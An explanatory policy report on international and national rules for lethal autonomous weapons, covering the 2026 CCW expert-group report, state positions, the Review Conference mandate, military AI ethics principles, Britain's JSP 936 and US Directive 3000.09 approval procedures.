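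Later that year the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so states could take part without conceding anything, whether or not they wanted a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft that delegations amended in 30 days of formal meetings over three years. They adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair presented it a few days later at a preparatory meeting for the next review conference, according to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

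### The definition

Paragraph 25 of the report contains what the chair called a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described such a system as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that had to be able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

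Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair explained for the record how delegations should understand it. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". The group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore can't take a weapon out of the category just by marketing it to operators who approve every target.

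The chair also explained an exception for attacks on a specific group of targets. The people who plan or carry out the attack must have chosen the group themselves, for instance by identifying a particular formation. The exception doesn't apply if the system selects its own targets from a category. The US directive draws almost the same line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Israel had argued for such an exception on the ground that, once people have chosen the target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human", according to another United Nations transcript.

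The example munition is a lethal autonomous weapon on this reading, because its signal library describes a category. Its status is less clear when the operator sends it after a single known vehicle, a flight that the US directive would treat as semi-autonomous. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that paragraph 25 still covers the weapon in that case, but the exception suggests that it doesn't. He said that delegations should read the parts of the paragraph together, which doesn't quite resolve the question.

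### The wording on human control

For most of the negotiations, the disputed phrase was "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The United States objected to it in 2025, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The US delegation said the phrase was a new term and not a requirement of existing law. It also opposed combining judgment and control "in a single package", since states understood them differently.

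The United States, Brazil, Norway and the ICRC all used the phrase "control and human judgment" when referring to the adopted report. In this new word order, "human" clearly describes only the judgment. A government could therefore argue that a timer or a geographical limit in the software supplies the control, as long as a person exercised judgment at some point. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", which fits this reading. But France's delegate took the report to confirm that humans exercise control over these systems, so the change in wording may not matter.

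The purpose attached to the phrase probably matters more. According to the chair's summary, the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. This doesn't support the view that a machine should never decide to kill, even lawfully. Ireland regretted that the role of ethical perspectives was dropped from the text in the final deliberations.

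Turkey recorded its own interpretation shortly before the report was adopted. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey interprets "must" in the text as referring to obligations that each state already has. Other governments don't have to share this interpretation, but those that do can accept the report without changing anything.

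The officer who launches the example munition over a desert that has been checked could plausibly claim to have exercised control and judgment under this wording. The officer who approves forty map symbols an hour seems to fall outside it. The report covers only autonomous weapons, and hers need not be autonomous because she formally selects each target.

### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

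Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully or that are unacceptable for other reasons. The second would allow the rest under restrictions, such as limits on targets, area and time.

Delegations disagree about whether the September report follows the two-tier approach. France and Spain said that it does, while Cuba complained that it doesn't. Both views are defensible, because the report includes a set of prohibitions but they add little to existing law. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that the report mostly recalls general principles, and according to a summary on the Lieber Institute website, it "does little more than reiterate" humanitarian law.

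Earlier drafts were more demanding. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the provisions in the July 2026 draft that the ICRC considered essential. Several were dropped in the last week of talks. Austria blamed "a few delegations", which it didn't name, for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute. The table compares the drafts with the adopted report, as Brazil, Ireland, Norway and the ICRC described it afterwards.

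| Provision | Drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires | In the July draft | Absent |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | In the July draft | Absent |
| Human judgment and control | Required, with four detailed practical measures | Required, with less detail on how to achieve it |
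| New legal review after a weapon is modified | In the June draft | Absent |
| Human authorisation for major changes to mission or target settings | Under negotiation | Absent |
| Attacks only on objects that are military by nature | In the December 2025 draft, gone by July | Absent |
| Prohibition on weapons that target people | Absent in July, though the ICRC asked for it | Absent |

Brazil considers the first of these prohibitions part of existing humanitarian law, so leaving it out doesn't make such weapons lawful. But a rule on predictability and traceability would have given officials a specific reason to look for flaws, such as a signal library that confuses military and weather radars, to document them, and to reject the weapon if they couldn't limit the consequences. Without the rule, officials have to derive these duties from general principles, and those in another country may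 conclude that fewer duties apply.

The ICRC wanted to restore the limit to objects that are military by nature. It also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. Besides its legal arguments about surrendering and wounded fighters, it warned that police forces could adopt such weapons and that armed groups and criminals could acquire them. The example munition searches for military radars, so it would pass both tests and belong in the second tier, where its users would face restrictions but no ban.

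### What governments want

Few governments now dispute that people need some control over autonomous weapons. The United Nations transcript of September's preparatory meeting shows that governments disagreed about who should decide what form that control takes and whether to negotiate binding rules on it.

Russia was the clearest opponent of additional restrictions or prohibitions. Speaking through an interpreter, its delegate said he did "not see any convincing arguments" for them. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but said its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

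The United States praised the agreement on a definition, which it said "has long eluded us". It didn't reject a treaty in that statement, but asked for several more years of work on "how IHL [international humanitarian law] rules apply". It proposed expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their own practice. Israel said little except that the outcome "does not prejudge the nature of our agreed recommendations" and that it was ready to keep talking.

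China called for "a mutually acceptable mandate" and supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies", but did not say whether the rules should be binding. This fits the Lieber Institute article's assessment that China's position preserves "a rhetorical commitment to human control" while leaving much open to interpretation. India wanted time to "continue deliberations" and asked governments to avoid "stigmatization" of emerging technologies. India's most concrete suggestion was that states report to each other on how they apply the agreed elements at home.

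Supporters of a treaty argued that more discussion would achieve nothing. Austria said that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", and Brazil, which had spoken for 47 states the week before, asked for "a legally binding new protocol". The ICRC called the report "a missed opportunity" but "far from a dead end", and urged states to agree on the missing prohibitions in treaty negotiations.

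Singapore made the best case for waiting to negotiate a treaty. It argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out, and that a premature one would fall short of the "gold standard" many hope for. Norway answered that negotiators can resolve the open questions during the negotiations. Singapore is probably right about effectiveness, but waiting for the most capable states would let them decide when negotiations start.

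### The General Assembly and the Review Conference

Treaty supporters do much better in the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote and none has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The American Society of International Law lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the three opponents. The resolution arranged informal talks in New York, but Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* explains that states opposed to discussions outside the CCW limited the talks to two days.

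In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC counts 163 states supporting it, according to Anews. Such resolutions show what most governments want, but they aren't binding and can't instruct the CCW.

The CCW's parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations had asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, as Khaama Press reported. After talking through the final night, the conference settled for less:

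- The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028.
- Its task is to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures.
- In 2028 it is expected to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, which could be a binding protocol.

The verb was a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni. He still expected the group to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, so the two-tier approach is still under consideration. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation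 mandate".

The new mandate is still a small advance on the old one. The group previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and now has to produce the instrument. But any party can block the text or a decision to make it binding.

News accounts differ on who prevented a stronger result. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Yeni Şafak, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, mentions only the United States and Russia. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), citing AP, is more cautious and says advocates blamed major military powers, including the United States and Russia, for resisting stronger language.

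*Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, summarises the most detailed account, which comes from the Guardian. Diplomats said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, whereas American delegates hesitated over a binding protocol but looked for a compromise. The summary is less clear about European states, which it describes as supporting a new protocol or being open to one, while also listing Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed a binding law. In September France had said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, although it was ready to accept something else for the sake of consensus.

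All these accounts list Russia among the objectors, and one objection is enough to block a negotiating mandate. Russia could therefore have blocked one whatever the United States did. The American position would become decisive only if Russia dropped its objection.

Support for negotiations has still grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70, of which 66 were parties to the CCW. At the November conference it counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. These counts don't measure exactly the same thing, and under the consensus rule a single party can block negotiations even if the other 127 support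 them.

### Voluntary commitments

Some governments have made voluntary commitments on military AI in general. The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of military AI. They also agree to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and not trust their output too readily. Finally, they agree to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, including most NATO members but not Russia, China or India.

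The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same month as the American launch. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about sixty countries endorsed a *Blueprint for Action*. It calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including measures relating to human judgment and control over the use of force. It also calls for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China, which had endorsed the first summit's call to action, did not endorse the blueprint. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document. The United States and China did not endorse it.

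The two largest military powers did not sign the A Coruña document, even though it has no legal force. This counts against the common argument for voluntary texts, which is that powerful states can sign them while giving up little. Voluntary texts can still be useful to the states that sign them, particularly the commitments on training, which a defence ministry can carry out on its own. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, by a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that governments are considering a range of options between a binding treaty and nothing.

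These efforts also overlap. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, describes the first informal UN exchanges on military AI, held in June 2026, as a chance to bring these efforts into one permanent forum. According to the paper, this is likely to be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to write rules together.

### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want a treaty could also negotiate one without the consensus rule. Human Rights Watch's *Alternative Processes for Negotiating a Killer Robots Treaty* (2022) recommended this after nearly ten years of talks without results, and pointed to earlier humanitarian disarmament treaties as models. Willing governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as another forum. In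 either case, no government could veto the text alone, so negotiators could restore the provisions dropped in September.

Singapore raises the main objection, which is that the treaty would lack the countries whose weapons matter most. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Members of a ban on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure to leave, especially if they believed that their enemies were gaining an advantage from the weapons.

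Supporters of the mine ban reply that it made the weapon disreputable and so influenced countries that never signed. India's request to avoid stigmatising new technologies suggests that governments take this effect seriously. The stigma would probably be stronger for weapons that target people than for the example munition, which most armies would see as an ordinary way to attack air defences.

The supporters also disagree about whether to leave the CCW. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate as much as Austria does, but it warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, because fragmented discussions could deepen the divisions between states. The new mandate gives governments that share this view a reason to stay until at least 2028.

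## The ethical principles defence departments have adopted

Since 2020, several defence departments have adopted their own short lists of ethical principles for military AI. These lists are broader than the CCW report, covering everything from personnel software to decision-support systems and weapons, but they are much less specific about attacks.

### The American, NATO and British lists

The US Department of Defense adopted five principles in February 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" means that the department tries to minimise unintended bias. The principles apply to both combat and non-combat functions, according to *AI Ethical Principles* (2021), a post by JAIC, the Pentagon's AI office at the time.

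The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had proposed that people remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems, according to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *Defense Innovation Board Report on AI Features Ethics Principles Recommendations* (2019). The adopted version, in the US Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, omits "outcomes". The omission may be only a matter of drafting, but it could matter because an officer can be responsible for using a weapon properly without being responsible for everything it hits.

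NATO adopted six principles in October 2021 as part of its first AI strategy. They follow the American list closely and add lawfulness. NATO calls them a baseline for its members, some of which already had their own principles. When NATO revised the strategy in 2024, largely because of generative AI, it kept all six. A separate NATO plan applies them to autonomous systems that use AI.

The UK Ministry of Defence published five principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022): human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Human-centricity means assessing a system's good and bad effects on people, including the targets of military action.

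| | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Britain, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility to ensure accountability | Clear human responsibility, accountability for outcomes, and defined means of human control |
| Understanding | Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology; methods and data sources are auditable | Applications are appropriately understandable and transparent | Relevant individuals appropriately understand systems and their outputs; the design makes this possible |
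| Reliability | Well-defined uses, with testing for those uses throughout the system's life | Much the same, including through NATO or national certification | Systems are demonstrably reliable, robust and secure |
| Switching a system off | Ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | Ability to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating it | No separate principle, though people must have means of control throughout the system's life |

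Australia, which is outside NATO, took longer to adopt an official policy. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 report from its defence science agency, covered responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, but it was advice from researchers. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) now covers the technology's whole life cycle. Australia has been cautious about stricter language in international talks. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, it did not join the 42 states that advocated "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at the CCW talks in 2025.

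### What the principles leave open

None of the American, NATO or British lists requires a person to approve each attack. They also don't ban any type of weapon, set a maximum error rate or specify how much time an operator needs to consider a target.

The British policy paper also requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". It doesn't specify that the person involved has to choose the target, so the officer who checks a stretch of desert and then launches the example munition could plausibly meet this requirement.

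British officials have also said they won't draw up a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, whether a system complies depends on how it does something, not on what it does. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that developers could make any given concept comply. This policy doesn't support the view that machines should never select people as targets.

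The principle of understanding is also weaker than it sounds. JSP 936 acknowledges that it can be impossible to explain a machine-learning system's individual decisions in terms a person can follow, and relies instead on testing to establish the overall risk. Article 36 wanted operators to know why a specific object was identified as a target. Under the British approach, the munition's operator might need to know only how often the signal library confuses one radar with another. The operator could then decide where to use the weapon, but could not catch a particular mistake before the munition dives.

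The principles apply to the officer who approves forty map symbols an hour because they cover the software that proposes her targets. JSP 936 says that a relevant expert should do additional checks on AI output when it supports risky decisions, and that project teams should identify other sources of information whenever software advises an operator. Her screen offers neither an expert's checks nor other sources. However, both provisions say "should", which in JSP 936 means recommended good practice, rather than "must", which means a compulsory requirement.

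### One principle in practice

The United States and NATO call a system "governable" when people can keep it within its intended function and switch it off if it misbehaves. JSP 936 turns the same idea into procedures that staff across the British defence ministry must follow, though it doesn't use the word. The table shows how some of them would apply to the example munition if its abort command were unreliable.

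| Duty | Who must see to it | Written evidence | What follows if the abort command is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess ethical risk at the outset and after material changes | The project team, with senior leaders reviewing the result | Ethical risk assessment, with an overall rating | A higher rating requires more senior approval |
| Test behaviour across the intended conditions and outside them | The testers and the owner of the risk | Test results, and a record of known weaknesses | Designers reduce the risk or report what remains; if it is too great, the project must not use AI |
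| Monitor the weapon in service | The organisation using it | Performance records | The organisation must withdraw the weapon until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it |
| Report on compliance every year | The organisation's executive board | Statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence | No specified penalty |

Who approves a project depends on its risk rating. The organisation running the project, such as the army or the navy, can approve minor and moderate risks. A body that oversees the whole ministry handles major risks. Critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to a minister. AI that delivers physical force gets special attention, but it doesn't automatically need a minister's approval.

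The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so teams have an incentive to be optimistic about the safeguards. A team that relies on the munition's abort command might rate the weapon as a moderate risk and keep the decision within the army, while a team that expects the enemy to jam the radio might send the decision higher up. JSP 936 also requires teams to analyse what an adversary could do, so a competent assessment would take jamming into account. One remedy is to limit the weapon in ways that don't depend on the radio. JSP 936 suggests limits on place, time and function, and the munition's search box and two-hour flight are examples.

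The rules assign duties less precisely than the table may suggest, because many of them require an action without specifying who must take it. Each major defence organisation therefore appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must create suitable roles and make sure someone fills them. When a project moves from development into service, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk.

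Teams can depart from requirements that they can't meet for a particular use of AI, if they assess and manage the additional risk. The cover note to JSP 936 calls the requirements in many ways an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. Even so, the requirements are a large advance on a one-sentence principle, because an auditor checking whether the munition was governable could ask for its risk assessment, its test results and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

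### Reports that Britain may let machines choose targets

Around the start of June 2026, the Financial Times reported in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that ministers were re-examining whether people should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because Britain's adversaries wouldn't care about having one. He insisted this was consistent with existing policy.

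He may have been right, because the policy never said that a person must choose every target. Carns pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht, told the Financial Times that removing people from targeting decisions would put "significant pressure" on the law on responsibility and the protection of civilians. But experts told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly forbids it.

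Britain has promised not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, which the government defined in a 2024 submission to the UN as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. The promise therefore doesn't rule out a weapon that selects its own targets, as long as officials judge the human involvement appropriate and somebody remains accountable. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that it would be helpful to work through what the government's phrase means, which seems right because the policy now depends on that meaning.

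The UK's official wording has not changed so far. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament after the CCW's November conference that people must be involved in using weapons that detect, select and engage targets. Officials have argued for more freedom, but ministers have not announced a change. The government started a review of its rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026, and it could loosen the policy considerably without changing the official wording.

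### Whether the American principles still apply

The status of the American principles is harder to establish because the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy in January 2026 and a presidential memorandum on AI followed in June. The US Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, is now in a historical collection under a banner warning that some information may be outdated. The banner covers the whole collection, so it isn't evidence that anyone has repealed the principles.

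The strongest evidence that the principles still apply to weapons is the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. But officials could remove that requirement in the update the White House has ordered. It is unclear whether the principles still apply to other military AI.

It is also unclear who applies the principles. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center promoted them until 2022, when the Pentagon merged it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which took over the work on responsible AI. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of that work continues.

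### Whether principles change practice

Critics have complained from the beginning that the principles are vague. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried in the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) that they were partly "ethics-washing", since the word "appropriate" is open to many interpretations. That word, or a variant, appears in all three lists.

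Defenders of these principles can reply that the practical effect of a general principle comes from the contracts, training and tests that officials base on it. On paper, JSP 936 supports this reply. It directs teams that buy AI to make suppliers prove their competence, and it requires tests that include realistic edge cases. It also calls for training that teaches users when to trust a system and when not to.

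The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) provides the fullest evidence of what happened after defence departments adopted their principles. It is based on the first annual statements under JSP 936. Seventeen organisations had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. Several had updated their internal policies, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. These are real changes to how the ministry works, although the ministry is reporting on itself.

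The same report describes the whole effort as being at a "formative stage". In all the statements, the most significant challenge was a lack of qualified people. Organisations also reported a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms, which weakens the claim that the principles already shape contracts. Three months later, the ministry took on a large project that needs both the experts and the contract terms. It named 26 companies to develop decision-support software for its Asgard targeting programme over four years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026).

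The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar gap in 2023. It reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, more than three years after adopting its ethical principles.

Even an organisation that takes the principles seriously can misstate them. The SSRO, a British regulator of defence contracts, says it follows the ministry's principles of "fairness, accountability, transparency and reliability", but only reliability is among the five the ministry published. The regulator did update its policies in line with the directive JSP 936 and complete a readiness review, so the directive seems to have influenced its conduct more than the list of principles did.

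The most useful evidence on weapons would be a case in which the principles led the ministry to stop or change a system. *Laying the Groundwork* gives no count of systems that the ministry refused, redesigned or withdrew on ethical grounds. Outsiders would struggle to produce one, because the second part of JSP 936, which sets out how to assess ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of military-ethics teaching cards. Suppliers know a little more because, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, a 2026 handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre indicates what evidence it will expect.

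The US defence department's "traceable" principle, adopted in 2020, commits it to ensuring that its staff understand AI technology. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation into the American strike that hit a school in Iran in February 2026. Officials told Bloomberg that some military staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, a targeting system, and had expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. If so, those staff lacked the understanding that the principle calls for.

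Critics also fear that Britain is weakening its safeguards while buying more military AI. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, says the ministry has replaced its AI Ethics Advisory Panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". It also says ministers exempted a £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development from "standard financial and procedural controls". The exemption does not necessarily cover JSP 936, and the new group may still discuss ethics. But losing the old panel would matter, because it helped write the principles and included critics of the ministry.

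Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and more transparency about how Britain deploys military AI. JSP 936 already makes much of the testing compulsory, so the more useful reform would probably be for the ministry to publish how often a test or ethical review has delayed, changed or stopped a weapon.

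## How the United States classifies and approves an autonomous weapon

American officials apply the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" through an approval procedure. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without Congress. In June 2026 the president ordered an update to the directive.

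The procedure dates from 2012. The department reissued it in 2023, keeping the core and revising the rest to reflect changes in technology, security and its own organisation, according to its news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group to help with reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the new version added no major limits but turned a vague review into a procedure that officials could follow.

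### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they kill or physically damage anything. It can apply to a device that picks out and jams drones as well as to a missile.

The policy does not cover mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles, cyber weapons, or munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by wire. Michael Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

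The directive also doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, which probably excludes most decision-support software unless it is part of a weapon system. The officer who approves forty map symbols an hour may therefore be using software that didn't have to go through these reviews, even though it could influence far more strikes than a single munition.

Every weapon the directive covers must go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and its operators need suitable training. Only some of these weapons also need senior review.

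### Who has to approve a weapon

Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

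Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. If troops use a weapon in operations, a service can't avoid the review by calling it a prototype. But the service could build and fly an experimental version without either approval, as long as formal development hasn't begun.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, as long as they have no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously.
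- **Operator-supervised weapons that defend people's bases, vehicles or ships** against attacks that are time-critical or that could overwhelm the defence by sheer numbers. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people.
- **Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels** on operations, again only against materiel.
- **Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force** against materiel, such as some jammers.

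The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or overwhelming. Oddly, this makes the written rules looser for a weapon that protects a drone boat than for one that protects a crewed ship.

None of the exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, so such a weapon always needs senior review. The directive doesn't prohibit it, although the ICRC would.

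It is less clear who decides whether a weapon is exempt. The armed services submit the weapons that need approval, so they probably make the first judgment about their own projects. Department guidance must require them to document any exemption, and the working group advises them if they ask. In 2023, Human Rights Watch called for more clarity about who is responsible for this decision.

### What the officials must verify

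| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training let them do so |
| Time, area and other limits | The weapon finishes attacks within the limits its users intend, or else stops or asks for input | No separate finding |
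| People and objects that aren't targets | The design and planned use account for the risks to them | No separate finding |
| Failure and interference | The design minimises the probability and consequences | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in use, data and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
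| Operators | No separate finding | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the interface |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles and responsible-AI strategy | Its deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The requirement for quick reprogramming means that if the example munition's library confused a military radar with a civilian weather radar, engineers would have to be able to correct the library before the error caused more harm.

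The standard for failures leaves more room for interpretation. The directive defines failure broadly, including human error, jamming and decoys as well as malfunctions. But officials only have to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive sets no numerical limit. It adds that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never attacking.

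Officials make a separate finding about the risk to people who aren't targets before development, but not before fielding. The risk should still come up before fielding, because officials must check that operators can use the weapon lawfully. But they know much more by then about where troops will use it, so that would be a better time to ask specifically about civilians nearby.

### No requirement for a human in the loop

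The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people believe that American policy does. Its main procedure is for approving weapons that can attack without a person's approval, and the department would not need that procedure if it had already ruled such weapons out.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead, a phrase that American diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately vague, according to Just Security.

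The directive allows fully autonomous offensive weapons if they first pass the reviews. Just Security reads it as meaning that the United States does not currently authorise any such weapon. That may be true in practice, and no public report contradicts it, but the text does not ban them. Project Whiplash, an American effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, might eventually produce a candidate for approval.

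### Three weapons in the procedure

The example munition needs both senior approvals. It is operator-supervised, but searching 400 square kilometres for radars isn't local defence, so no exemption applies.

Officials would probably decide that the planning involves enough human judgment, since an officer sets the box and the two-hour limit. They should have more trouble with the risk to civilians, because the munition can't detect a bus or a block of flats beside a radar. One solution would be to approve the munition only for sparsely populated areas.

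A commander who then wanted to use the munition in a city would need a new approval. The directive requires one if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the original approval doesn't cover them. Adding another air-defence radar to the library might not require a new approval, but adding the radios that infantry carry probably would, because the munition would then target people on foot.

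Using the munition against one known vehicle would be a semi-autonomous attack, but the weapon would not be exempt because it still has a search mode. The manufacturer could remove that mode to qualify for the exemption. Because the exemption depends on intended use as well as capability, the service might instead argue that it never intends to use the mode.

A weakness of the directive is that a weapon could enter service without senior review and become autonomous later through a change in orders. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in this way without approval, but the ban works only if commanders know about it and follow it. The chair of the CCW talks avoided the problem by emphasising what a system can do.

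A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, with a crew member able to stop it, is exempt from senior review. It qualifies because it attacks equipment, protects a ship with people on board, and has only seconds to respond. The navy must still test the gun, train the crew and obtain a legal review. If the navy later adapted the gun to search for missile launchers on land, the new version would need senior review because it would no longer be local defence.

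The third weapon is a drone whose operator sees a tank on video and marks it. The drone then follows that tank and dives into it, even if the radio link fails. The drone is semi-autonomous because the operator selected the individual target, so it doesn't need senior review. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the link.

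A small change to the software could alter the result. If the tank disappeared behind a building and the drone picked a similar tank instead, the drone would have selected a target by itself. A service that intended it to do this would need the same approvals as for the example munition. If the operator steered the drone by wire all the way to the tank, the directive probably wouldn't apply.

### The legal weapons review

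All three weapons need a legal review, whether or not they need senior approval. Lawyers must check that the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of armed conflict. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires member countries to review new weapons. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its own policy requires these reviews.

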